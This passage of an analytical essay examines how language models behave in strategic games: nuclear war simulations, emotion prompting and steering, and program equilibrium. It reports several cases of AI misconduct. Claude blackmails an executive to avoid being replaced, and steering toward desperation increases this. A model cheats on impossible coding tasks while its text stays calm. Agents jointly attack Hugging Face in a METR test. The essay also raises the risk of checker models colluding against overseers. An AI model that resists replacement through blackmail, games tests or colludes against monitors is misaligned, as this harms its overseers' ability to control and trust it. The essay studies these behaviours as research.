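Payne also describes the models' assessments of their opponents as unprompted, but the prompt asked for them in the first step of every turn. It could not make them accurate, however. On a ladder that runs up to 1,000, Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But many opponents did much the same thing turn after turn, so a player who always predicted a repeat of the last action might have done well too.

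The worst predictions came when an opponent's past behavior was no longer a good guide to its next move. A player relying only on GPT-5.2's usual behavior would expect more restraint, even when GPT-5.2 was losing with almost no turns left and, given its goal, had reason to gamble. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted another threat.

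The deception is also less clear than it first appears. One passage of the study describes the announcements as a way to communicate within a turn, but in the detailed description players see them only after the turn ends. If players did see them only then, an announcement couldn't mislead an opponent about that turn, although it could affect what the opponent expected later. In GPT-5.2's surprise attack on turn 19, the announcement matched the action it chose. GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour had misled Gemini, and GPT-5.2 may not have planned this.

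Gemini chose to start a full nuclear war in a scenario whose prompt almost recommended it. According to the prompt, the enemy might launch within hours, whoever struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". Claude was more sceptical in the same scenario. It noted that the intelligence it had was only moderately reliable and began by returning its forces to their starting positions.

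The rules also discouraged concessions. A player who concedes loses territory to any opponent who doesn't, and gets nothing in return. The Cuban missile crisis ended with a trade in which Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A bargain like this is impossible in Payne's game, because it counts only territory, and whatever one side gains the other loses. A person playing to win would also have had little reason to concede, though some might have done so anyway to spare the imaginary population.

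*Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists five ways that war games run with language models can fail, including escalation through *adjudication*, the process of deciding what each move achieves. In Payne's game, a formula decides how much territory changes hands, and it rewards whichever side escalates further. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe their own game, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They argue that the source of the escalation is still unknown. Researchers could narrow down the source by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could replay Payne's games with the same leaders and models but give both sides points for every turn without fighting.

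### Gambling when about to lose

In 2018, Payne expected that machines would not take bigger risks when losing. GPT-5.2's last-minute attacks don't settle whether that was wrong, because calculation alone can also favour a last gamble. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Either calculation or desperation could have produced that reasoning.

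*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a much simpler game that varies how well the player is doing. The model advises a nuclear-armed country in the final round of a contest with a country that has no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guarantees victory, and the other country can't retaliate. In the prompt, the nuclear-armed country's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians. The table shows how often five of the nine models launched in 30 runs with English prompts.

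| | Losing badly | Level | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

Opus launched only when it was losing. This pattern fits a player who hates to lose, but it can also arise without any special dislike of losing. Suppose a player gains 10 points for victory and loses 7 points for destroying the other country.

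- If it is losing, launching raises its chance of victory from 0% to 100%. This is worth 10 − 7 = 3 points, so it launches.
- If the sides are level and it has a 50% chance anyway, launching is worth 5 − 7 = −2 points, so it holds back.
- If it is sure to win anyway, launching gains nothing and costs 7 points.

Any penalty between 5 and 10 for destroying a country produces Opus's pattern, while GPT-5.2 acted as if the penalty were close to zero. On this account, the two models differ only in the size of the penalty, and a person who would accept defeat before destroying a country just has a higher one. By the prediction test, that is a difference of degree. Neither this calculation nor loss aversion explains why Haiku launched more often when it was level than when it was losing.

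To isolate loss aversion, an experimenter would have to keep the odds the same and change only the description. The experimenter could tell one group of models that their country has lost ten of its twenty towns, and another that it has captured ten towns after starting with none. If the first group gambles more, it is responding to the loss itself. Payne cites one of his earlier papers, which claims in its title that *prospect theory*, the standard psychological account of loss aversion, "emerges in large language models". If that result holds up, his 2018 prediction was wrong about language models, though it could still be right about a program trained purely by self-play.

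One of Payne's games is hard to explain by calculation alone. The players knew that even a game with no deadline would stop after 40 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one side was slightly behind as the end approached, yet it never did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. A player who gambles whenever defeat is otherwise certain should have gambled there too. The prompts for games with deadlines added vivid descriptions of defeat, such as the loss of all the minerals or the execution of the country's leaders. GPT-5.2 probably responded to these descriptions as well as to the number of turns left.

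Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, in which human raters reward some answers over others, taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, and that enough pressure can overcome that tendency. Nobody outside OpenAI can check his explanation. If he is right, the model's restraint came from the raters' judgments rather than from fear.

Payne's other prediction about loss aversion, that AI would favour attackers, remains untested. In his tournament the attacker won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If attacking made no difference, the attacker would win at least 10 about 41% of the time. The attacker also always led State Alpha, so any advantage could have come from Alpha's weapons.

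### Recognising the nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States also held back in Vietnam, where its enemy had no nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a norm had developed against using nuclear weapons at all. American leaders came to see them as abhorrent, and even those who didn't share this feeling knew that others did. Sceptics give more weight to practical worries, such as setting a precedent that other countries might follow.

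In their written reasoning, all three of Payne's models treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as a special step, but at least one side passed that point on the escalation ladder in 95% of games. In Bicchieri's terms, the models showed knowledge of the norm but little preference for following it. One prompt made the norm easier to disregard by mentioning the taboo and then telling the player that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is annihilation.

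The 95% probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. The ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above a strike on a military target, so a player who only made the threat would count as having passed the first strike. Claude threatened cities in most of its games but never attacked them, and GPT-5.2 tried to keep its strikes to military targets. The models seem to have treated destroying cities as the limit, whereas people since 1945 have avoided any use of nuclear weapons.

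In another study, the models' reluctance to use nuclear weapons was much closer to that of humans. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a country in 76 crises. The models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

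Part of the contrast with Payne comes from counting games instead of decisions. A player who uses a nuclear weapon on 2% of turns will use at least one in about a third of 20-turn games. The rest may come from the task, since Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, with no territory to win and no opponent to beat. The models' recommendations weren't very stable. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

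Language can also change how strongly the taboo affects a model. In Touchent's game, when the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs with an English prompt but only 17% with a Japanese one. When Claude was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with the English prompt and none with the Japanese one. Touchent then repeated the winning position with an English prompt and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and the loss of millions of lives, which the prompt didn't mention.

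Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries the memory of the people they killed. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's launches also fell to zero in French when it was winning, though French made almost no difference when the sides were level. Still, the result is good evidence that machines can pick up human norms from text, since a model with no fear of nuclear war launched less often because of the language it was reasoning in. But GPT-5.2, which must have been trained on much of the same writing, launched at least 93% of the time in every language.

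Human horror at mass death isn't very reliable either. The psychologist Paul Slovic has long studied *psychic numbing*, in which people's concern fails to keep up with the number of victims. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry less about AI having alien values than about it amplifying blind spots that people already have.

### What people do in the same position

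The Strategist presents it as a finding that AI models are more likely than people to escalate to war, but names no study. Payne's games can't support that comparison because they had no human players.

To compare language models with humans, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play, in teams, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and asked older OpenAI models, including GPT-4, to simulate teams in the same scenario. Payne says the study showed that the models were significantly more aggressive. Touchent, who quotes the study directly, reports the weaker claim that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. The scenario had no nuclear options, so the study can't show whether experts would have used nuclear weapons less than Payne's models did.

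Lamparth and colleagues also found that describing the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' simulated decisions. Real teams of pacifists would presumably make different decisions about war from real teams of sociopaths, so this is some evidence that those models lacked a human kind of variation. Newer models may well do better, and Gemini's enthusiastic portrayal of an unpredictable leader suggests that they do.

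Older war games help show whether the models used nuclear weapons only because nothing real was at stake. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though using them would have killed nobody. So imaginary stakes alone don't make players reckless. But those players had colleagues watching who might remember what they did, and their games had no formula that awarded territory for escalating.

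Ordinary people can be less restrained. In a survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), most Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Whether a model looks unusually willing to use nuclear weapons therefore depends on whether we compare it with officials in a war game or members of the public in a survey.

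Some models' decisions also depend on nationality. Jensen and colleagues found that, in otherwise identical crises, models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but 10% when advising the United States. In an informal test of newer models, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 could launch a strike that would save 1,000 of its own civilians by killing 1,000 of the enemy's. It struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show the same pattern. People also commonly value some foreigners' lives more than others.

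Jensen and colleagues would like researchers to test human experts on the same scenarios next. They expect this to require a wide range of experts, because experts can disagree sharply about the same crisis. If a model's answers fell within the range of the experts' answers, it would be hard to argue from its recommendations that it is a different kind of strategist.

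## Can something in a machine do the work that emotion does in people?

Jones's temper protects his briefcase because theft sets it off, because it makes going to court seem worth the money, and because Smith can tell that he has it. How the anger feels to Jones plays no part in deterring Smith. A *functional emotion* is an internal state that affects behaviour as an emotion does, whether or not its owner feels anything. If a machine had a state with the same triggers and effects as Jones's temper, and others could recognise it, that state should deter thieves just as effectively.

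Some strategic uses of emotion don't need all of this. Damasio's somatic markers narrow a person's options even if nobody else notices the markers. A player can predict an angry opponent without feeling anger itself, but it needs a model of how anger works, which DORA apparently lacked when it played Diplomacy.

### Three ways a machine could get one

A language model might acquire emotional states from human text. Keeping track of a character's fury helps the model predict what the character will do next, and the model could later use the same mechanism to choose its own actions. If so, researchers should find these states in a model trained only to predict text. The model should also use the same states for any character it writes about.

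Reward training might also produce states that work like emotions. Suppose a program plays a long game in which partners who get away with cheating once will cheat again. Programs that retaliate do better, so training could create a lasting record of who cheated that affects many later choices. Good evidence would be a state that appeared during reward training in a program with no human data, and whose removal lowered the program's score. A rule for punishing one kind of cheating wouldn't be enough, because human anger affects other judgments too. For example, the angry Americans in Lerner's study also thought further attacks were less likely.

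Developers could also build such a state deliberately. The grim trigger strategy, which never cooperates again after an opponent defects, is already a crude grudge. Researchers wouldn't have to search for a mechanism that developers wrote themselves. They could test whether opponents treat the program more carefully once they know about the mechanism.

### Telling a model that it is angry

The easiest way to give a language model an emotion is to write it into the prompt. In *EAI*, Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024) did this with five emotions before having models play bargaining and cooperation games. Some prompts gave no cause for the emotion, some named the other player as the cause, and some named an unrelated cause.

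The table shows the averages over five runs for GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version). In the *dictator game*, one player divides the money and the other has no say.

| Emotion in the prompt | Offer in the dictator game | Offer in the ultimatum game | Ultimatum offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| Anger | 22% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Disgust | 27% | 28% | 5% |
| Fear | 32% | 37% | 24% |
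| Happiness | 40% | 37% | 62% |
| Sadness | 34% | 37% | 15% |

These effects are large, but the angry responder is no use as a strategist. It faced a fixed list of offers, at least one of which gave it 80% of the money or more, and it refused almost all of them. Anger makes a threat effective only if the other side can avoid provoking it. A proposer facing this version of GPT-3.5 can't avoid provoking anger, so it has no reason to offer more.

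Mozikov and colleagues also compared the direction of each effect with earlier experiments on people. In English, anger made all 11 models accept fewer offers, as it does with people. But angry people in those experiments made higher offers in the ultimatum game, while anger lowered the offers of nine models. The models may have been following what people write about anger, since angry characters in books are seldom generous.

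Overall, the models matched people poorly. There were 15 effects to compare, five emotions in each of three roles. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral came closest, matching the direction of the human effect in nine, but guessing "up" or "down" at random would match seven or eight. GPT-4 matched four, partly because emotions often made no difference to its play. One of GPT-3.5's nine matches is doubtful, because the comparison lists happiness as lowering its acceptance rate, while the repeated runs in the table show a rise.

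The models' responses to emotional prompts matched people's more closely in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Happiness led to more cooperation, as it does in people, while anger and fear led to more defection, especially in the larger models. Emotional prompts also got GPT-4 to take turns in the battle of the sexes, which it had not done without them.

Later work has not settled how human these effects are. Stepin, Mozikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in *B3Emo*, whose title calls emotion a "double-edged sword". *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), a study of buyer and seller programs with assigned emotions, still treats as open the question of whether such programs reproduce human emotional patterns.

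Prompting a model to be angry tests only how well it can play an angry person. For anger to serve the same function in a machine as in a person, the situation has to provoke it.

### Outrage over one point

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) left the emotion out of the prompt. A player watched somebody divide 30 points with a third person, and could then wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points. The study compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated players based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All players rated how good or bad they felt, from −100 to 100, before choosing.

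The models punished more often than people. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high, and the price affected it less. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. People and o3-mini were both more likely to punish when they reported more unpleasant feelings, but the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was stronger in o3-mini (−0.73) than in people (−0.19).

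As punishing meant giving up more points, emotion had less influence on people's decisions but more on those of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Frank's theory requires anger to keep influencing decisions even when acting on it means a loss, so in this respect the two models are closer to his ideal punisher than people are. But the models had no use for the points they gave up. The result would mean much more if punishing used up something a model needed to complete its task.

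Liu and colleagues then ran the experiment without asking some players how they felt. Both people and models punished less when they weren't asked, and the researchers call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models. The experiment shows only that reporting an emotion affects the decision. Once a model has written that it feels −80, that number is part of the text it builds on, and punishing the divider is the natural continuation. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the number reflected an internal state.

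### Finding desperation in a neural network

Anthropic's researchers did this with their own Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate":

1. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt a given emotion, without using the word itself. There were 1,200 stories for each emotion.
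2. They recorded the network's activity while it processed each story, and averaged it over all the stories for that emotion.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions. What remained was a list of numbers, or *vector*, for what was distinctive about desperation, say.
4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000.

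Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the network's activity or subtracting them, which researchers call *steering*. In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant and reads that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it by the same amount towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

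Blackmail is a threat, so this experiment comes close to testing what emotions do in strategy. Mild steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with. Like GPT-3.5 refusing every offer, it carried out the punishment when it should have held it back. Jones's anger works better because it leads to punishment only after the theft.

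In another version of the scenario, "desperate" was highly active as the model noted that it had seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. Something similar may have happened when GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear strikes near a deadline, but Payne could see only what it wrote.

The vectors seem to come mainly from human text. They apply to users and fictional characters as well as to Claude, and their activity before and after the model's later training had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. Later training made the model more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful" and "spiteful". These findings support the first of the three routes and suggest that later training adjusted what the model already had. They don't show whether reward training could create such states from nothing.

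Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that Claude feels anything, or that its emotions work as human ones do. They also found no lasting mood. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion helps predict the next few words. The researchers trained a separate detector to look for a lasting state, but in ordinary text it responded most to passages with little emotion. The model may recreate an emotion from the earlier conversation whenever one is needed. The researchers accept that their methods could have missed a lasting state.

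In a comment titled *how emotions affect llms*, Stanford's Luo Lab calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains. For strategy, the more important question is whether other models respond the same way, and so far the results are less consistent. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered several small models in seven types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. Emotions changed the models' choices, but the changes were often unstable, and some went in the opposite direction from people's.

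The steering in that study may also not have produced the intended emotions. As a check, Lin and colleagues steered one layer of a model at a time and asked it what it felt. At a strength similar to those used in the games, steering towards fear didn't make "fear" the model's top answer at any of 88 layers. In the games they steered a third of the layers at once, which may have worked better.

### Can anyone see it?

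Frank thought emotions make threats believable partly because people can't help showing them, but a language model can easily produce text that shows no sign of them. In another of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, and steering it towards "desperate" made it cheat far more often. In one example, its writing stayed calm and methodical while it cheated. Its developer could have detected the state by measuring the vector, but somebody negotiating with the model would have seen only the text.

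Models must also read other players' emotions, and the evidence that they do this well is mixed. Claude separately tracks the other speaker's emotion in a conversation. But in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), models judging how angry a betrayed business partner would be didn't appear to consider who was to blame, which matters a great deal to people. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), one model explained that it would cooperate partly because of the other player's "likely regret from the last round". But models of this type in the study cooperated only about 60% of the time in a game where cooperating was best whatever the other player did, so the talk of regret may have had little to do with the choice.

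### A temper with an off switch

Suppose a company instructs its purchasing program to be furious with late suppliers and to cancel their contracts, even when cancelling costs the company more than the delay. A supplier who expects to be late can phone the manager and ask her to delete the instruction. She will want to, because following it would lose the company money, so the supplier has little to fear. An emotion inside the network can be overridden too, because its developer can steer the model towards calm. And if the model recreates its anger from the earlier conversation, anyone can remove the anger by clearing that conversation.

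Hirshleifer's theory requires a passion that the person who has it can't switch off, but a machine's owner can remove its functional emotions. This is a serious objection to the idea that those emotions could serve the same purpose as human ones. It applies to promises too, because a machine with a working sense of guilt is a safe partner only until its owner sees a large enough profit in removing that guilt.

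One reply is that a commitment works if the other side believes the state will last, even if the owner could remove it. The belief needn't be strong. Smith left the briefcase alone if the chance of anger was above about 4%, so if the briefcase belonged to a machine with a temper, a 10% chance that the machine's owner would fail to calm it down in time would be enough to deter him. Human anger also fades, and friends talk people out of it, but people still take angry threats seriously.

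The reply is right about what deterrence requires, but it doesn't explain why suppliers would believe that the company will leave the fury switched on. Every company would like its suppliers to believe this, so merely saying it gives them no reason to. The company could convince them by canceling a few contracts at a loss, but a perfectly calm company could build the same reputation that way, so the emotion would add nothing.

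People may also start with different beliefs about machines than about other people. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,552 participants, who trusted and cooperated less when they knew that the other player was a language model. Such distrust makes machines' promises less credible, but it may not weaken their threats. In the RAND war game that Payne described, each side expected the other's machine to escalate quickly.

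The objection also depends on who can change the model. A model can't normally rewrite its own instructions or retrain itself, so its anger may bind the model even though it doesn't bind the company. This matters when the owner can't reach the machine. If a navy sends out an underwater drone with orders to retaliate, and the drone is out of radio contact for a month, the navy can't call it off during that time, even if it changes its mind. An enemy who knows this has good reason to believe the threat.

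## Does being a program change the game itself?

A drone that nobody can call back makes a believable threat because of its situation, regardless of how it works inside. Programs can also be in situations that people never face, because someone can copy a program exactly, reset it to an earlier state, run it in advance to see what it will do, or read its code. More skill or speed would not make any of this possible with a person. If these possibilities change how a game should be played, they create a difference in kind, even between a person and a machine that reason in exactly the same way.

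### A deal between two programs

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, but defecting is the best response whatever the other player does. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed this game so that each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses.

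Suppose the other player submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." These are some of your options:

| Your program | You play | The other player plays | Your points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| The same program with an extra space | Defect | Defect | 1 |

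If both players submit the matching program, neither can gain by replacing it. Any change to one program breaks the match, so the other program defects, and nobody can get more than 1 point against a defector. Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs.

The usual argument for defecting compares your two options while holding the other player's choice fixed. Here the other player's choice depends on your program's text, so the argument no longer applies, even though the players are no kinder or better at reasoning.

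Readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. If both players submit "always defect", neither can gain by switching programs, so that is an equilibrium too. Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce very uneven results, as long as each player gets at least the 1 point they could guarantee themselves by defecting. For example, two matching programs might have you always cooperate while the other player defects half the time. You would average 1.5 points and the other player 4, but any change to your program would leave you with at most 1. Players who can read each other's code can trust each other, but they still have to agree on how to divide the points, and may need a norm or a focal point to do so.

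### When an extra space ruins the deal

Two companies that both wanted to cooperate would almost never write identical programs by accident, so researchers have looked for programs that can cooperate with others written differently.

One approach, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it can't. It never cooperates with a program that always defects, because a reliable proof system can't prove something false. But when two of these proof-seeking programs play each other, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate, so it looks as if neither can start.

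They can start because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. When a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if the system had a proof of it, the system can also prove the statement itself.

1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If there were a proof of it, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. The system can prove step 2 from the code alone.
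4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement.
5. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but Andrew Critch and colleagues (2022) showed that the argument still works with a high enough limit on proof length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put this kind of reasoning into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

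*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation usually starts another, but the chain ends when a program cooperates outright, which on average is the 20th. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back to the real game. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, or 1.2 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, although the game has only one round.

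Simulation gets much harder with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if each of three programs simulates the other two, every simulation starts almost two more on average. With the 5% figure, the average would be 1.9, so the number of simulations would keep growing.

Players may also know only a little about each other, such as how an opponent answers a few questions or which company made it. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when they were given more information about each other. The researchers see this partly as a danger, because developers sometimes use one AI system to check another, and two systems that can predict each other well may cooperate against the people who rely on the check.

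### Language models that show each other their code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests whether language models can read this kind of program. The researchers showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) was right 88% of the time with comments removed and the programs' names disguised, and 84% of the time with nearly every name in the code replaced by gibberish.

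An opponent that reads your program can make defecting unprofitable even if it sometimes misreads the code. Suppose it cooperates unless it detects that your program will defect. If it detects this with probability q, defecting earns you 5 − 4q points on average. When q is above one-half, that is less than the 3 points you would earn by cooperating. But the 239 programs came from a public library, and their authors weren't trying to hide anything. A program written to deceive would probably be harder to read.

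Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write programs to play each other. Over ten meetings, each copy could revise its program after seeing its opponent's previous version. In the prisoner's dilemma, each meeting lasted ten rounds. The current programs could also read each other's code during play. Some copies had instructions to maximise their scores, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped.

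The deceptive copies didn't do much better than their opponents. In a coin-collecting game, one planned to hide how far ahead its program looked by using a decoy function and harmless names, but the finished program included only the harmless names.

The programs used their opponent's code most in the first meeting and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on variants of tit for tat, which requires only a record of past moves. So although the models had an advantage that human players lack, they soon went back to a strategy that people have used for decades. Players can benefit from cooperating in a repeated game even if they can't read each other's code, so these games don't test Tennenholtz's result for a single round.

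In a smaller experiment, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten 20-round games, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves, and once both had cooperated in a round, they nearly always did so again. They did this without identical code, but the same model had written both programs, and the instructions suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat as a fallback.

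### Playing against your own copy

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld argue that AI agents differ in some ways from the players game theorists usually study, and that these differences create both problems and opportunities for cooperation. One of the stranger cases is a game between two copies of the same agent.

Suppose you are one of the copies and will play the prisoner's dilemma once against the other. It has the same memories and instructions as you, but you can't read its code or communicate with it. Should you cooperate?

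Under *causal decision theory*, you choose the action with the best effects. Your choice has no effect on what your copy does, so the usual argument for defecting applies. Your copy reasons the same way, so you both defect and get 1 point each.

Under *evidential decision theory*, you choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Your choice is excellent evidence of what your copy will choose, so you can expect 3 points if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. Cooperating can be better even if the other player isn't an exact copy. If it makes the same choice as you with probability r, whichever choice you make, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

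Causal theorists object that this mistakes evidence for influence. On their view, a player who cooperates with a copy gets 3 points but would have got 5 by defecting. Evidential theorists reply that players who reason causally keep getting 1 point, while those who reason evidentially get 3. Philosophers have disagreed about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a similar puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

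Language models add a complication, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose two copies each cooperate 90% of the time, using separate random numbers, and both know this. They will make the same choice 82% of the time. But neither copy learns anything new about the other from its own choice, because the other has a 90% chance of cooperating either way. Defecting is then the better choice under evidential theory too.

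The dispute matters less to a developer who chooses one program for both copies. Her choice causes both to cooperate or both to defect, so under causal theory she should make them cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) also considers the problem from the point of view of the players' designers.

Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) put questions about such problems to models from several companies. The models' views varied a lot, but those that did better on questions with an agreed answer leaned more towards evidential reasoning. This leaning may come from their training text, and a model that endorses cooperating with its copy may not cooperate when it plays. Olivia Long and Carter Teplica (2025) came closer to testing behaviour by having models play a repeated public-goods game. Telling models that they were playing against themselves instead of another AI agent changed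 how much they cooperated, though they didn't always cooperate more.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test. Duclaux and colleagues note that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational if each agent cared only about its own run. But agents with the same training and task may have shared a goal, in which case they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma. The attack therefore doesn't establish that the agents cooperated because they reasoned about being similar.

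### Contracts, price promises and hired thugs

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, write that agents that can respond to each other's source code have possibilities for commitment that are "unavailable to humans". People come quite close with contracts, however. Much like the matching program, a contract has both people sign the same text, and neither is bound unless the other signs.

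Just as contracts need a court to enforce them, Tennenholtz's programs need something like a third party, a computer that both players trust to run the programs they submitted. If your opponent could show you one program and run another, reading the one you were shown would be useless.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives another human example, shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. Suppose that two shops buy kettles for £30, sell them for £50 and make this promise. If one cuts its price to £45, the other's price falls to £45 as well, so the first wins no customers from it and earns £5 less on each kettle. Both shops can keep charging £50 without ever discussing it. (This is cooperation between the shops, at their customers' expense.)

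People also bind themselves by choosing who acts for them. Schelling pointed out that extortionists use thugs and sadists to collect their money, because a victim might doubt that a more reasonable person would carry out the threat. Hadfield and Koh think AI will make this kind of delegation more flexible, since an owner can in principle choose an agent's preferences instead of finding someone who already has them. They also warn that this flexibility could destroy the gains from bargaining. If two owners are dividing ten coins, and each gives its agent an unbreakable rule to refuse anything below six, no split will satisfy both agents, and neither owner will get anything.

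The players in Tennenholtz's game are programmers, so people can use program equilibrium too, by writing a few lines of code and letting the code play. Program equilibrium therefore doesn't require a different kind of mind. But a person who plays this way exposes only the program. Unlike a person, a machine player could, in principle, expose everything that determines its choices.

### A nuclear threat on autopilot

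A machine that retaliates automatically might make a nuclear threat believable, as the expectation that survivors will want revenge does. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was only partly automatic. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to decide whether to launch.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find a fully automated threat more believable. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles against Russian forces. In another, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In a third, he added that a computer would launch the weapon automatically.

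In a 2023 survey of 800 members of the public, respondents rated Russia about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out its threat when the threat was automated. 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when it wasn't. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

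In October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament considered all three versions:

| | Vague threat | Explicit threat | Explicit and automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
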